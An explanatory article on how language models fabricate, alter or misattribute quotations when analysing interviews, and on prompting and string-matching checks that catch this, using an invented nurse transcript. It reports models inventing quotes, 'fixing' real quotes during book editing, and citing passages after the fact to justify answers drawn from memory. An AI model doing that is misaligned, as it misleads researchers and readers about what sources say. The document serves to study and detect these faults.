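# Verbatim quotes and structured outputs as checks on fabrication in language-model text analysis

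## Text analysis with language models and the ways it fabricates

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, based on patterns in an enormous body of earlier text. Researchers now use models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to summarise what people said in interviews, open-ended survey answers and documents. The summaries usually contain quotations, but some of these do not occur in the source, and some genuine ones don't support the claims they accompany. The usual name for both faults is hallucination, which means model output that is false or that its source does not support. A fabricated quote is a specific kind of hallucination in which text presented as a quotation does not occur in the source.

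One remedy is quote anchoring, which requires each claim to include an exact passage from the source. Ordinary software can then run a verbatim check, which tests whether the quoted string occurs in the source, so nobody has to trust the model about that. How much this helps depends on the task and on how the model produces quotations.

### Codes, themes and a small transcript

Qualitative analysis is the systematic reading of text such as interviews to describe and interpret what people say. According to Salgado, Kendall and colleagues (2026) in *LLMs in Qualitative Research*, a typical question is why people interpret their experiences in certain ways, and how social or institutional settings influence those interpretations. They insist that the analyst's theory and lived experience shape the analysis, so interpretation is not a purely technical step. Two careful analysts can therefore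 label the same sentence differently without either being wrong, but whether somebody spoke the sentence is a matter of fact.

The labels are codes. A code is a short label that an analyst attaches to a passage to record what it is about. *Practical Strategies for Health Equity Researchers to Enhance Analytic Rigor*, a methods guide, compares codes to sticky notes on the parts of the data that the analyst will want to find again, and warns readers not to confuse them with themes. A theme is a broader pattern of meaning that groups several codes. The codebook lists the codes with their definitions, the cases where each one does and doesn't apply, and an example quote for each. (Human analysts, in other words, were already tying labels to quotes before language models arrived.)

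An analyst can derive codes gradually from the data (inductive coding) or start with a list of codes (deductive coding). In framework analysis, the example of deductive coding that *Qualitative Research for One Health* gives, the list comes from policy questions. *Comparing the Efficacy and Efficiency of Human and Generative AI* compared the two procedures on the same text messages. The inductive team wrote their own codebooks, agreed on a final one, applied it, and then collapsed the codes into themes. The deductive team began with codes from theories of behaviour change, such as the health belief model. When a language model codes from a ready-made list, some codes will have no matching passage in a given interview, and the model may fill them anyway.

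The following exchange is invented. Each row has a segment ID, a fixed identifier for one numbered piece of the source.

| Segment ID | Speaker | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interviewer | Has the new rota affected you? |
| 2 | Nurse A | It changed twice in March and nobody told us why. |
| 3 | Interviewer | Did you think of leaving? |
| 4 | Nurse A | Not leaving, no. I was tired, but my team kept me going. |
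| 5 | Nurse B | I did look at other jobs, once. |

An inductive analyst might give segment 2 the code "unexplained changes" and segment 4 the codes "fatigue" and "support from colleagues". With many more interviews, a theme about colleagues making up for poor management might emerge. A deductive analyst working for a hospital with a staffing problem would start with the code "intention to leave". Segment 5 is a weak candidate for that code, and segment 4 is explicit evidence against it.

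### How a model writes a quotation

A person who wants to quote Nurse A copies the words. A model, unless someone has built a copying tool around it, writes them out afresh. It does so in tokens, the units of text it processes, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, offer the rule of thumb that 1,000 English words take about 1,300 tokens. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt (here the instructions and the transcript) and whatever it has written so far. It picks one token, appends it, and starts again. If x is the prompt and y₁ … yₙ are the output tokens, the probability of the whole output is the product of the steps:

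P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Nothing in that product is specific to quotations. The model generates an opening quotation mark like any other token, and it generates the words after the mark by the same procedure as the words before it.

Suppose the model is quoting segment 4 and has written "I was". It gives "tired" a probability of 0.90, "exhausted" 0.06 and "worn" 0.04 (made-up numbers, ignoring every other token). If it samples from those probabilities, one time in ten it will write a wrong word and then continue fluently, as in "I was exhausted, but my team kept me going." That sentence is close in meaning to the original, but it is not a verbatim quote.

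Users can reduce this risk by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, the probability of "tired" rises from 90% to about 99.4%. Lowering the temperature makes unlucky draws rarer but doesn't help when the wrong token is the most probable one. Salgado and colleagues also point out that many commercial services don't guarantee identical output even at temperature zero, because of rounding in the graphics processors.

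A language model can rank the wrong token highest even when the right one is in the prompt. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conjecture that this happens because models copy by matching local context: the model finds an earlier stretch of text similar to what it has just written and predicts whatever followed it. If the source is repetitive, several stretches match, and the model may continue from the wrong one. The researchers asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and other models to reproduce strings that fitted easily into their inputs. All of them failed on a substantial share, and accuracy fell as the strings became more repetitive. The researchers had chosen strings of two symbols and lists of periodic measurements for their repetitiveness, so the failure rates don't carry over to interviews. The mechanism might still apply, because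 people in interviews start many sentences with the same words, such as "I was".

*When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes a test closer to ordinary quoting, in which models had to return the exact passage of a scientific article that described, for example, a procedure or a sample. Three small open models reproduced the passage exactly 62% of the time on average, and the frontier model DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 77% of the time. In some errors, the model switched to a plausible but wrong token in the middle of a passage. In others, it kept copying past the end of the passage or, in one example, stopped after the first sentence of a longer procedure. The scoring counts a passage with the wrong start or end as a failure even if every word in it is genuine, so DeepSeek's 23% failure rate does not measure how often it invented text.

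Longer passages are also harder to copy exactly. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) attributes failures to small errors that compound, with an exponential effect that makes perfect transcription rare beyond some length. For illustration, if each token independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, a 20-token quote survives intact 98% of the time and a 1,000-token passage only 37%. Interview quotes are mostly short, which makes them easier to copy exactly. In one small check, reported in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025), all 21 sampled quotes were in the data.

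Copying errors explain quotes that are nearly right. Models also invent whole sentences, partly because of the limits of the context window, the maximum amount of text, input and output together, that a model can process at once. Salgado and colleagues describe a researcher who uploads dozens of transcripts to a chat interface. If the total exceeds the window, the system cuts or ignores earlier portions, and the researcher may never notice. If the researcher then asks for a quote from one of the missing interviews, the model has only general patterns to work from, such as what nurses tend to say about rotas. A model can still invent quotes when the transcripts fit in the window, since models attend unevenly across long inputs, as Sharpton and colleagues note.

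Models also often answer when they should decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace this to grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who optimise for those benchmarks get models that guess. Asking for "a quote about burnout" from an interview that contains none seems to create the same situation, although the paper doesn't discuss interviews. The paper also argues that fitting a model to the distribution of language causes errors wherever the model can't tell valid statements from invalid ones, contrary to the popular idea that next-word prediction itself is to blame. Models can make errors even when the evidence is in the prompt. In ten trials,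 DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one.

### Six kinds of error

The invented transcript is long enough for each of the main errors.

| Error | What a model might write | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated quote | Nurse A: "Management never listens to us." | The sentence is in no segment. |
| Altered quote | Nurse A: "It changed twice in March and nobody told me why." | Segment 2 has "us", not "me". |
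| Wrong speaker | Nurse A: "I did look at other jobs, once." | The words are Nurse B's. |
| Interviewer speech coded as data | "Did you think of leaving?" under the code "intention to leave" | The words are the interviewer's question. |
| Genuine quote, unsupported claim | The new rota wore Nurse A out: "I was tired" | Nurse A gives no cause for the tiredness. |
| Claim too broad for its evidence | Most nurses looked for other jobs: "I did look at other jobs, once." | The evidence is one nurse out of two. |

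Fabricated and altered quotes differ in degree, and even a small alteration can change what a quote means. Replacing "us" with "me" turns a complaint about how a hospital treats its staff into a personal grievance. The two attribution errors are harder to catch because every word is genuine. A check that searches the whole file will find "Did you think of leaving?" and pass it. Giving Nurse B's words to Nurse A is the worse error in this transcript, since Nurse A has just denied thinking of leaving.

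The unsupported claim about the rota is probably the easiest of the six to miss. Strictly, a quote supports a claim when the quote alone establishes everything the claim says. "I was tired" establishes that Nurse A was tired, but not that the rota caused it. Whoever wrote the summary guessed at that cause, which is reasonable given that the interview opened with the rota.

### A published case

*The Future of Truth*, a book by the media entrepreneur Steven Rosenbaum about AI's effect on truth, came out in May 2026. Within a week, the Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, a syndicated New York Times report, described more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotes in the parts the Times had reviewed. The technology journalist Kara Swisher denied saying the words attributed to her. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotes credited to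 one of her books weren't in it. A quote from Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, was real but came from a 2023 radio interview, not the book Rosenbaum cited. A quote from the philosopher Lee McIntyre began with his own words and continued with words he didn't recall using.

Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude in the research, writing and editing, and had disclosed this in the acknowledgments. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, published in Fortune that October, Rosenbaum (2026) reported 26 quotes that failed scrutiny. *Steven Rosenbaum*, the notes to a podcast interview (Harbinger, 2026), gives about 20 "AI-fabricated" quotes. The counts may differ because a real quote with the wrong source fails scrutiny without being a fabrication.

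The case is instructive because the book had been through five editorial rounds, more than 4,000 tracked changes and, by Harbinger's count, some 30 people. By Rosenbaum's account, crude errors such as dead links and false document identifiers were easy to catch, but some errors that read cleanly survived. In places the AI had "fixed" quotes during editing. Rosenbaum is an author explaining an embarrassment, so the account calls for some caution, but it fits Sharpton and colleagues' general point that hallucinated content reads as fluently as accurate content. Editors who read for sense and style had little to alert them to the errors.

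Interview analysts can check quotes much more easily than Rosenbaum's editors could. A book can draw on anything published or said on the radio, whereas an interview study has a closed set of transcripts that software can search in seconds.

### Existence, support and representation

Three questions cover the six errors. Does the quote exist? Does it support the claim? Does it represent the material?

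A quote should count as existing only if the stated speaker said it in the stated source. A search of everything Broussard has said would find the Broussard quote, but a search of the cited book would not. Checking for existence in this sense catches fabricated and altered quotes, quotes attributed to the wrong speaker, and interviewer speech presented as a participant's. Software can do most of this checking if the transcript has reliable speaker labels. Support is harder to check because a person or program has to compare the quote with the claim and notice, for instance, that the claim mentions the rota and the quote doesn't. Representation can't be checked one quote at a time. To know whether "most nurses" is fair, an analyst needs to know how many nurses there were and what the others said.

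A text can pass on one of these questions and fail on another. McIntyre told the Times that the ideas in the flagged quotes were consistent with McIntyre's work, so a false quotation can express a roughly fair claim. A summary that says "one nurse looked at other jobs", with segment 5 quoted exactly and credited to Nurse B, passes on existence and support, but if it leaves out segment 4, it will still give readers the wrong idea of that ward.

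## Asking the model to quote before it interprets

Verbatim quotes give software something to check, and they also influence the claims that follow them. If a model has just copied out Nurse A's "Not leaving, no", those words come directly before the claim it writes next. In a long interview, the original may be thousands of tokens further back.

If the claim comes first, the influence runs the other way. Write x for the prompt, q for the quote and c for the claim:

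Quote-first: P(q, c | x) = P(q | x) × P(c | x, q)

Claim-first: P(c, q | x) = P(c | x) × P(q | x, c)

The joint probability of a quote and a claim can be factored in either order, so a perfectly consistent model would produce the same distribution of quote-claim pairs whether it quotes or interprets first. Language models are not guaranteed to be that consistent, and a model may respond differently to the two orders because they are different prompts.

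### The two orders on the transcript

An analyst at a hospital with a staffing problem might want to know whether Nurse A intends to leave. When asked to quote first, the model copies what Nurse A said about this: "Not leaving, no. I was tired, but my team kept me going." It then writes its claim with that quote just above it in the context. It is now likely to write "Nurse A was tired but was not thinking of leaving" and unlikely to write "Nurse A wants to leave," which would contradict the quote.

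In the claim-first order, the model might begin with "Nurse A is thinking of leaving because of the new rota", because the code list contains "intention to leave" and many tired nurses in the training data presumably did want to leave. The model then has to supply a quote, and the most likely words are those that best fit the claim. It could cut "I was tired" out of segment 4, attribute Nurse B's "I did look at other jobs, once" to Nurse A, or make up a sentence. The correct output would be that no passage supports the claim, but a prompt that demands a quote for every claim doesn't allow that answer. The quote is therefore an after-the-fact rationalisation of a claim the model had already made.

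Asking for the quote first doesn't always prevent this. The model can still copy only "I was tired" and then attribute the tiredness to the rota. Many current models also write out reasoning before the visible answer, so they may reach a conclusion before writing the quote, even if the quote comes first in the answer. Regardless of the model, though, this order lets a program check the quote before the model writes any claim about it.

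### GopherCite and Attribute First

GopherCite, an early system built around verbatim quotes, was designed to answer questions from web pages and back each answer with an exact passage. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind described it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). They found no suitable training data, so they gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, a few examples and had it write tens of thousands of candidate answers with quotes. Human raters picked out the good ones, and the team trained Gopher briefly on about 5,000 of them. The trained model's quotes on new questions were verbatim around 75% of the time. To make every quote verbatim, the team added constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would depart from the source.

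Next, raters compared pairs of answers, and the team used 33,242 rated pairs to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer a rater will prefer. The team used the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers and to score answers during reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

In the final evaluation, raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether its quote was enough to show that the whole answer was true. GopherCite's answers met both criteria on 80% of 115 factual questions, compared with 83.5% for answers and evidence that people had selected. They met both on 67% of 121 questions that called for an explanation. Much of this performance came from choosing among candidate answers, since the briefly trained model's first answer met both criteria on only 50% of the factual questions.

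GopherCite could also decline to answer, replying "I don't know" when the reward model's score fell below a threshold. When it attempted only the 70% of questions with the highest scores, the pass rate rose above 90% for factual questions and above 80% for explanations.

GopherCite gave its answer first, then the title of the page, then the quote. This order let the team score an answer without its evidence, or ask for evidence for a claim that somebody else had supplied. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to ensure that the quote was the reason for the answer. The reward model was given the quote but not the rest of the page, so it could not penalise a passage that the next sentence contradicted. A good rating also did not mean that an answer was true. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the slogan, and the raters marked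 the answer as plausible and supported.

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, turned the order round. Their method has three steps:

1. **Select.** The model copies relevant spans from the documents. Software looks for each span in the source and drops any that it can't find.
2. **Plan.** The model sorts the surviving spans into groups, one for each sentence of the answer, and puts the groups in order.
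3. **Write.** The model writes one sentence at a time from that sentence's group of spans and the sentences already written.

Given the nurses' transcript, the model might select segments 2 and 4, put them in separate groups, and write one sentence about the unexplained changes and another about Nurse A's colleagues. The segment behind each sentence then serves as its citation, so nobody has to search for evidence afterwards.

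Human judges compared a version that plans and writes in a single step against ALCE, a prompting method in which the model cites whole documents as it writes.

| Task | Measure | ALCE | Attribute First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Sentences fully supported by their citations | 87.6% | 94.4% |
| Question answering | Time to check an answer | 59 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Summarisation | Sentences fully supported by their citations | 89.3% | 79.9% |
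| Summarisation | Time to check a summary | 47 seconds | 22 seconds |

The drop in summarisation is partly due to the length of the cited text, since a whole document is more likely than a short span to contain everything a sentence says. Of the 109 sentences that judges found unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence of the source or the one next to it. Because the two methods also differ in how much text they cite, the comparison can't isolate the effect of order. The shorter checking times probably result more from the short spans than from when the model selected them.

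### Do models cite after the fact?

Rationalisation is hard to spot in finished text because a citation that the model chose for a bad reason can still be correct. For example, a model that knows from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can answer from memory and then cite a passage that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. (RAG is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and puts them in the prompt.) They call a citation faithful only if the passage supports the statement and also helped to cause it.

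The researchers tested Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer with citations. Cohere's prompt has the model write its answer once without citations and then again with them, so the answer is settled before the citations appear. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. The phrase alone is not evidence, so a model that cites passages for their content should ignore it. In the runs where the phrase came up again, Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

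Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They also asked the same questions with nothing pasted in, a control that the original lacked. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon summary instead. When they pasted words into relevant passages that the model had not cited, the citation moved to the altered passage for about 14% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9% on a third set and 3% on web text.

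The control mattered most for passages that the answer had already cited elsewhere. These passages appeared among the citations 79 to 90% of the time after the pasting and 100% of the time without it, since the researchers had picked them because the model cited them. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the same claim, the pasting accounted for 11 to 20%. They also concede that the whole test has an innocent explanation, because a model told to answer from the passages can cite the cartoon passage without disobeying once the words are in it.

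Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, avoided that ambiguity by replacing a value in the passages, usually a date, with a false one and asking again. An answer with the false value came from the passages, and one with the original value came from the model's memory. Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of classifiable answers came from memory. Four of the models attached citations to nearly all of these answers (89 to 100%), although the passages no longer contained the original value. The models answered from memory more often when the false date was further from the original.

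In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) swapped internal signals between runs of Llama-3.1-8B with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one, and measured how this changed the model's tendency to start a citation. The model's decision to cite relied heavily on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. Its internal state at the answer was not among the decisive factors. They conclude that citing can run in parallel to answering, though they studied only one small model and mostly single-fact questions.

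None of these experiments used interviews, and the analogy is imperfect because no model has memorized what Nurse A said. But a model has learned what nurses tend to say, and the experiment with false dates suggests that it may be most likely to override the source when the source is surprising. This is a concern because surprising answers are often the reason for doing interviews. Still, if a quote fully supports its claim, the reader has little reason to care how the model chose it. The harm is greatest when a transcript contains evidence on both sides and the model returns only the evidence that supports its claim.

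### A direct test of the order

The controlled comparison in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) does not support the expectation, which follows from the points above, that quote-first prompts give better results. Elbakian and Carton gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 300 items sampled from each of five datasets, with tasks such as deciding whether a scientific abstract supports a claim. The models quoted evidence before choosing a label in one condition and after choosing it in another.

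The order made no significant difference for Gemini. For GPT-4, it made a significant difference on three datasets, and the claim-first order was more accurate on all three. With that order, GPT-4 got 89.7% correct rather than 86.1% on reading comprehension, 87.0% rather than 83.3% on scientific claims, and 83.5% rather than 78.3% on health claims. Elbakian and Carton suggest that having to justify a label in advance slightly hurts accuracy.

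Asking for quotes at all was more clearly useful. On the two datasets with long documents, quote-first prompts raised accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points over otherwise similar prompts that asked for no evidence. The models could usually produce valid quotes, but on one dataset of long scientific articles, GPT-4 returned no valid quote for 40% of items and Gemini returned none for 25%.

These are old models, and choosing from two or three labels is a much narrower task than interpreting an interview. The study also reports quoting failures only for the quote-first order, so it can't show which order produces more fabricated quotes. Still, it is the most direct evidence here, and it means that accuracy can't be the argument for quoting first. Quote-first is probably still the better default for interviews, because software can reject a bad quote before the model builds a claim on it. The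 drawback is that the model can't later use any passage it missed at the start.

### Wording the request

*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, found that 78% of studies relied on prompting to get models to cite evidence. The wording of the prompt matters. For *Attitudes and Willingness to Participate in Drug Clinical Trials* (2026), a study of cancer patients in China, Yu, Lyu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 analyse 11 interviews and 219 online comments. Their first prompt asked for themes and, for each theme, "2 key quotes or phrases". In a trial on 20 comments, this prompt allowed paraphrased summaries, which made the quotes hard to verify, and the format varied between responses.

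The revised prompt asked for exactly two verbatim quotes per theme in a fixed structure and ended with the instruction "Ensure all quotes are copied exactly as they appear in the source text." Yu and colleagues report that the output became more consistent and easier to verify. They give no counts, and they changed the wording and the format together, so this is a report from practice rather than a measurement. The revised prompt also still has the model state each theme before quoting. If only one good passage supports a theme, requiring exactly two quotes pressures the model to come up with another.

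Examples in a prompt can undo its instructions. *LLM-TA* (Raza, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analysed focus groups with parents of children with a heart condition, and one of its prompts asked for a direct quote from the transcript. But the sample response printed alongside it has "Many participants reported feeling excluded during physical education activities" in quotation marks. That sentence is a researcher's summary, and a model that imitates it will put summaries in quotation marks.

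Two papers use stricter wording in their prompts. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for research papers, includes the instruction "Never paraphrase, modify, or add to the original text" and tells the model to return an empty list for any document that contains nothing relevant. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) uses one prompt to have the model list every relevant sentence, complete and unaltered, on its own line, and another only to have it choose the best order for presenting them.

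A prompt for the nurses' transcript could combine these ideas:

> Copy every passage in which a participant talks about leaving or staying, including passages that point in opposite directions. Copy word for word and give the segment ID. Do not shorten, correct or join passages. If there are none, return an empty list and stop. Then, under each passage, write one claim that the passage establishes by itself. If it establishes nothing about leaving or staying, write "no claim".

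A model that followed these instructions would return segments 4 and 5, claiming that Nurse A was not thinking of leaving and that Nurse B once looked at other jobs. The word "participant" excludes the interviewer's question. The ban on shortening quotes keeps "I was tired" together with "Not leaving, no". Pairing each claim with one quote makes the two easy to compare, but it rules out claims that need several passages, such as claims about most nurses. Menick and colleagues list the same limitation for GopherCite.

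Allowing the model to return nothing removes the pressure to guess that comes from having to fill every slot. Khan and Bhuyan told theirs to reply "I don't know" if the passages were insufficient, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 17 to 37% of questions, depending on the dataset. They didn't score whether it declined the right ones. The other instructions are supported mostly by the fact that they are sensible and that working teams use them. None of these teams reports testing the same prompt with and without a given instruction.

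Models can still make copying errors when instructed to copy a text exactly. Beck, Cucinella and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts*, asked GPT-5.5 to support each point about a design workshop with a verbatim quote and to state which part of the transcript it came from. They still checked every quote against the transcripts.

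## Checking quotes against the source by string matching

The simplest verbatim check accepts a quote only if exactly the same string, or sequence of characters, occurs somewhere in the source. Many genuine quotes fail that test, for instance because the transcript has a curly apostrophe and the model wrote a straight one. Programmers therefore add more lenient tests, usually in this order:

| Test | What it tolerates | Quote from the nurses' transcript that passes |
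|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | my team kept me going |
| Normalised | Differences in case, dashes, quotation marks and spacing | My team kept me going |
| Elided | Gaps marked with an ellipsis, if the fragments occur in order | Not leaving, no … my team kept me going |
| Fuzzy | Any small difference | I was tired, but the team kept me going |

The more lenient tests rescue more genuine quotes, but they also let more false ones through.

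### Exact and normalised matches

A model is very unlikely to invent a twenty-word sentence that happens to be in the transcript, so an exact match is strong evidence that the quote is real. But a plain search ignores word boundaries, so it will find "happy with the rota" inside "I was unhappy with the rota". Programmers can prevent this by requiring matches to start and end at word boundaries.

In a normalised match, the software converts both strings to a standard form before comparing them. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a cautious version that replaces typographic quotation marks and dashes with plain ones, collapses runs of whitespace, and then looks for the quote as one continuous span in the cited passage. Many programs also ignore differences in capitalisation and standardise accents, since a computer can store "é" either as one character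 or as an "e" followed by an accent.

Matching quotes against PDFs takes more work. Imran and Solanky (2026) report in *ResearchQA*, a benchmark of questions about scientific papers, that faithful quotes regularly failed an exact match because text extraction had left hyphens at line breaks and spaces in the middle of words. Their program normalises both strings and, as a last resort, removes all the spaces. This allows a match despite errors such as "ques tion", but it also makes "she is now here" identical to "she is nowhere". The risk of a false match is probably worth taking with a PDF, but there is little reason to take it with a clean interview transcript.

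It's hard to anticipate every harmless difference. Sadki (2026), in *Research in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a script that blocked two reports by the Geneva Learning Foundation because it could not match 17 quotations. Fourteen were verbatim, but the script had not allowed for attribution lines inside quotation blocks, doubled quotation marks in CSV files, or formatting symbols that a participant had typed into her answer. The model had altered the other three, by tidying a stray space and smoothing a phrase.

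The foundation spent an hour on the diagnosis, which was worth it to catch three altered quotes. False alarms matter more when nobody investigates them. In *Do More Roles*, the code drops any quotation that fails the check and ignores any assertion left without a valid one. If a system like that lacked a normalisation rule it needed, it would discard good evidence without anyone noticing.

### Quotes with an ellipsis

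For an elided match, the software splits the quote at the ellipsis and checks that the fragments occur in the source in the same order. Applied to the whole nurses' transcript, this test accepts the following quote:

> I was tired … I did look at other jobs

The first fragment comes from Nurse A in segment 4, and the second from Nurse B in segment 5. Together they describe a tired nurse who looked for other work, which nobody in the transcript said. Some programs ignore very short fragments. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which applies the exact, normalised and elided tests to answers about clinical guidelines, sets the limit at ten characters. "I was tired" has eleven, so that limit would not exclude it.

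Requiring the model to give a segment ID with each quote solves this problem. The software searches only that segment, so the spliced quote fails because neither segment 4 nor segment 5 contains both fragments. The software can also check attribution by looking up who spoke the segment and comparing that with the name the model gave, and it can reject any quote from an interviewer's turn.

An ellipsis can still do damage within a single segment:

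> It changed twice in March … told us why

Both fragments are in segment 2, in the right order, with only the words "and nobody" between them. Limiting the length of the gap wouldn't help, since the most important word in a sentence can be very short. It is safer to ban ellipses and have the model return two separate quotes, although leaving out the words between them can still mislead a reader.

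### Edit distance

Fuzzy matching gives a score instead of a yes or no. The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, d, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer string puts quotes of different lengths on one scale. *SFT-TA* (2025), which compares themes written by models with themes written by people, uses this formula:

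similarity = 1 − d / max(length of string 1, length of string 2)

Identical strings score 1. If a model changes "my team" to "the team" in "I was tired, but my team kept me going", turning "my" into "the" takes two substitutions and one insertion. The new version has 39 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 3/39 = 0.92. Changing "nobody" to "somebody" in segment 2 also takes three edits (replace "n" with "s", then insert "m" and "e"), but the sentence is longer, so the similarity is 1 − 3/50 = 0.94.

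| Change | Edits | Longer length | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "my team" to "the team" in segment 4 | 3 | 39 | 0.92 |
| "nobody" to "somebody" in segment 2 | 3 | 50 | 0.94 |
| "told us" to "told me" in segment 2 | 2 | 48 | 0.96 |
| "I was tired" to "I was fired" | 1 | 11 | 0.91 |

(The lengths exclude the final full stops.) With a threshold of 0.93, the software would reject the nearly harmless change to "the team" and accept the one that reverses what Nurse A said. The formula counts the characters in an edit, which have little to do with how much the edit changes the meaning. The problem is worse with long quotes, since adding "not" to a 200-character quote leaves the similarity at 0.98.

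A stricter threshold wouldn't fix this, because it would reject too many genuine quotes. For *TimeStampEval* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote sentences with the kinds of small differences that speech-to-text software and editors introduce, such as changed punctuation, added or removed filler words and light substitutions. The changes were meant to preserve the meaning, but the rewritten sentences were on average only 91% similar to the originals. A threshold low enough to accept a sentence with that similarity would also accept "somebody told us why".

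Counting words instead of characters has the same weakness. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses how new a research paper's contributions are, computes 2M/T, where M is the number of matching tokens (here, roughly words) and T is the total number in both texts. It counts a piece of a quote as matched from 60% upwards. Consider this version of segment 2:

> It improved twice in March and management told everyone why

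Seven of the ten words match, so the score is 14/20, or 70%. *OpenNovelty* also accounts for how many pieces of a quote match and how close together they are, but neither would help with a single short sentence like this one.

The measured fabrication rate also depends on the threshold and on which passages are counted. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted facts from climate papers with a supporting passage for each, and software flagged a fact as a hallucination if its passage's similarity to the source text fell below a threshold. The hallucination rate was 7.7% at a threshold of 80% and 6.1% at 70%. Without passages from tables and figures, which Gemini and the PDF reader had interpreted differently, the rates were 1.4% and 0.6%.

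Fuzzy matching is more useful for finding the passage a model was probably trying to quote. The software can then show a person the two versions side by side, or replace the model's wording with the source's. (Methods that build the quote from the source in the first place don't need matching at all.)

### Word search and embeddings in soak

A paraphrase may share so few characters with the original that edit distance can't distinguish it from a fabricated quote. The soak tool for qualitative analysis with language models uses two scores to try to tell them apart. Its documentation explains the scores in *Quote Verification Approach*.

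The first score comes from BM25, a widely used search algorithm that *Understanding the BM25 full text search algorithm* explains in detail. soak cuts the documents into overlapping windows, each slightly longer than the longest quote, and looks for the window that best matches the words of each quote. In its standard form, BM25 adds up the following over every word w in the quote:

rarity(w) × f(w) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(w) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / average L)]

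f(w) is the number of times the word w occurs in the window, and L is the window's length. A rare word such as "rota" adds more to the score than "the". The setting k₁ (1.5 in soak) limits how much repeated occurrences of a word add to the score, and b (0.4) controls how much the score is lowered for long windows.

The second score compares meanings. soak trims the best window to the likely boundaries of the quote and computes an embedding of each text, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. soak's documentation interprets the two scores like this:

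| BM25 | Cosine similarity | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Verbatim quote |
| Low | High | Paraphrase, for a person to review |
| Low | Low | Invention, to reject |

"Colleagues helped me carry on" would probably count as a paraphrase of segment 4, since it has a similar meaning but shares almost no words with it. A sentence about parking charges would score low on both measures. "Management never listens to us", the fabricated quote from the invented examples, is harder to classify because it is close in topic to the complaint in segment 2. Imran and Solanky decided against embeddings because an invented quote on the right topic can pass.

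BM25 can also miss a reversed meaning, because it ignores word order and the "somebody" version of segment 2 shares nine of its ten words with the original. Embeddings often miss it too. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about Fulbright grants, one saying that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity was 0.96, and it rose to 0.98 after the researchers negated one of them. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embeddings failed a similar test, which required them to rate a sentence as much closer to its paraphrase than to its negation.

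Therefore, soak would probably count a reversed quote as verbatim. It would also list the quote near the bottom of its spreadsheet, where a reviewer is least likely to look, because the least certain matches come first. Running an exact or normalised test first would fix this, because only quotes that passed it would count as verbatim. One study of qualitative coding, *Improving Quantized Model Performance in Qualitative Analysis with Multi-Pass Prompt Verification* (2026), starts with a direct search. It then accepts quotes with an embedding similarity of at least 0.80, and people check the cases that remain inconclusive. A reversed quote might pass that low threshold and never be checked by a person.

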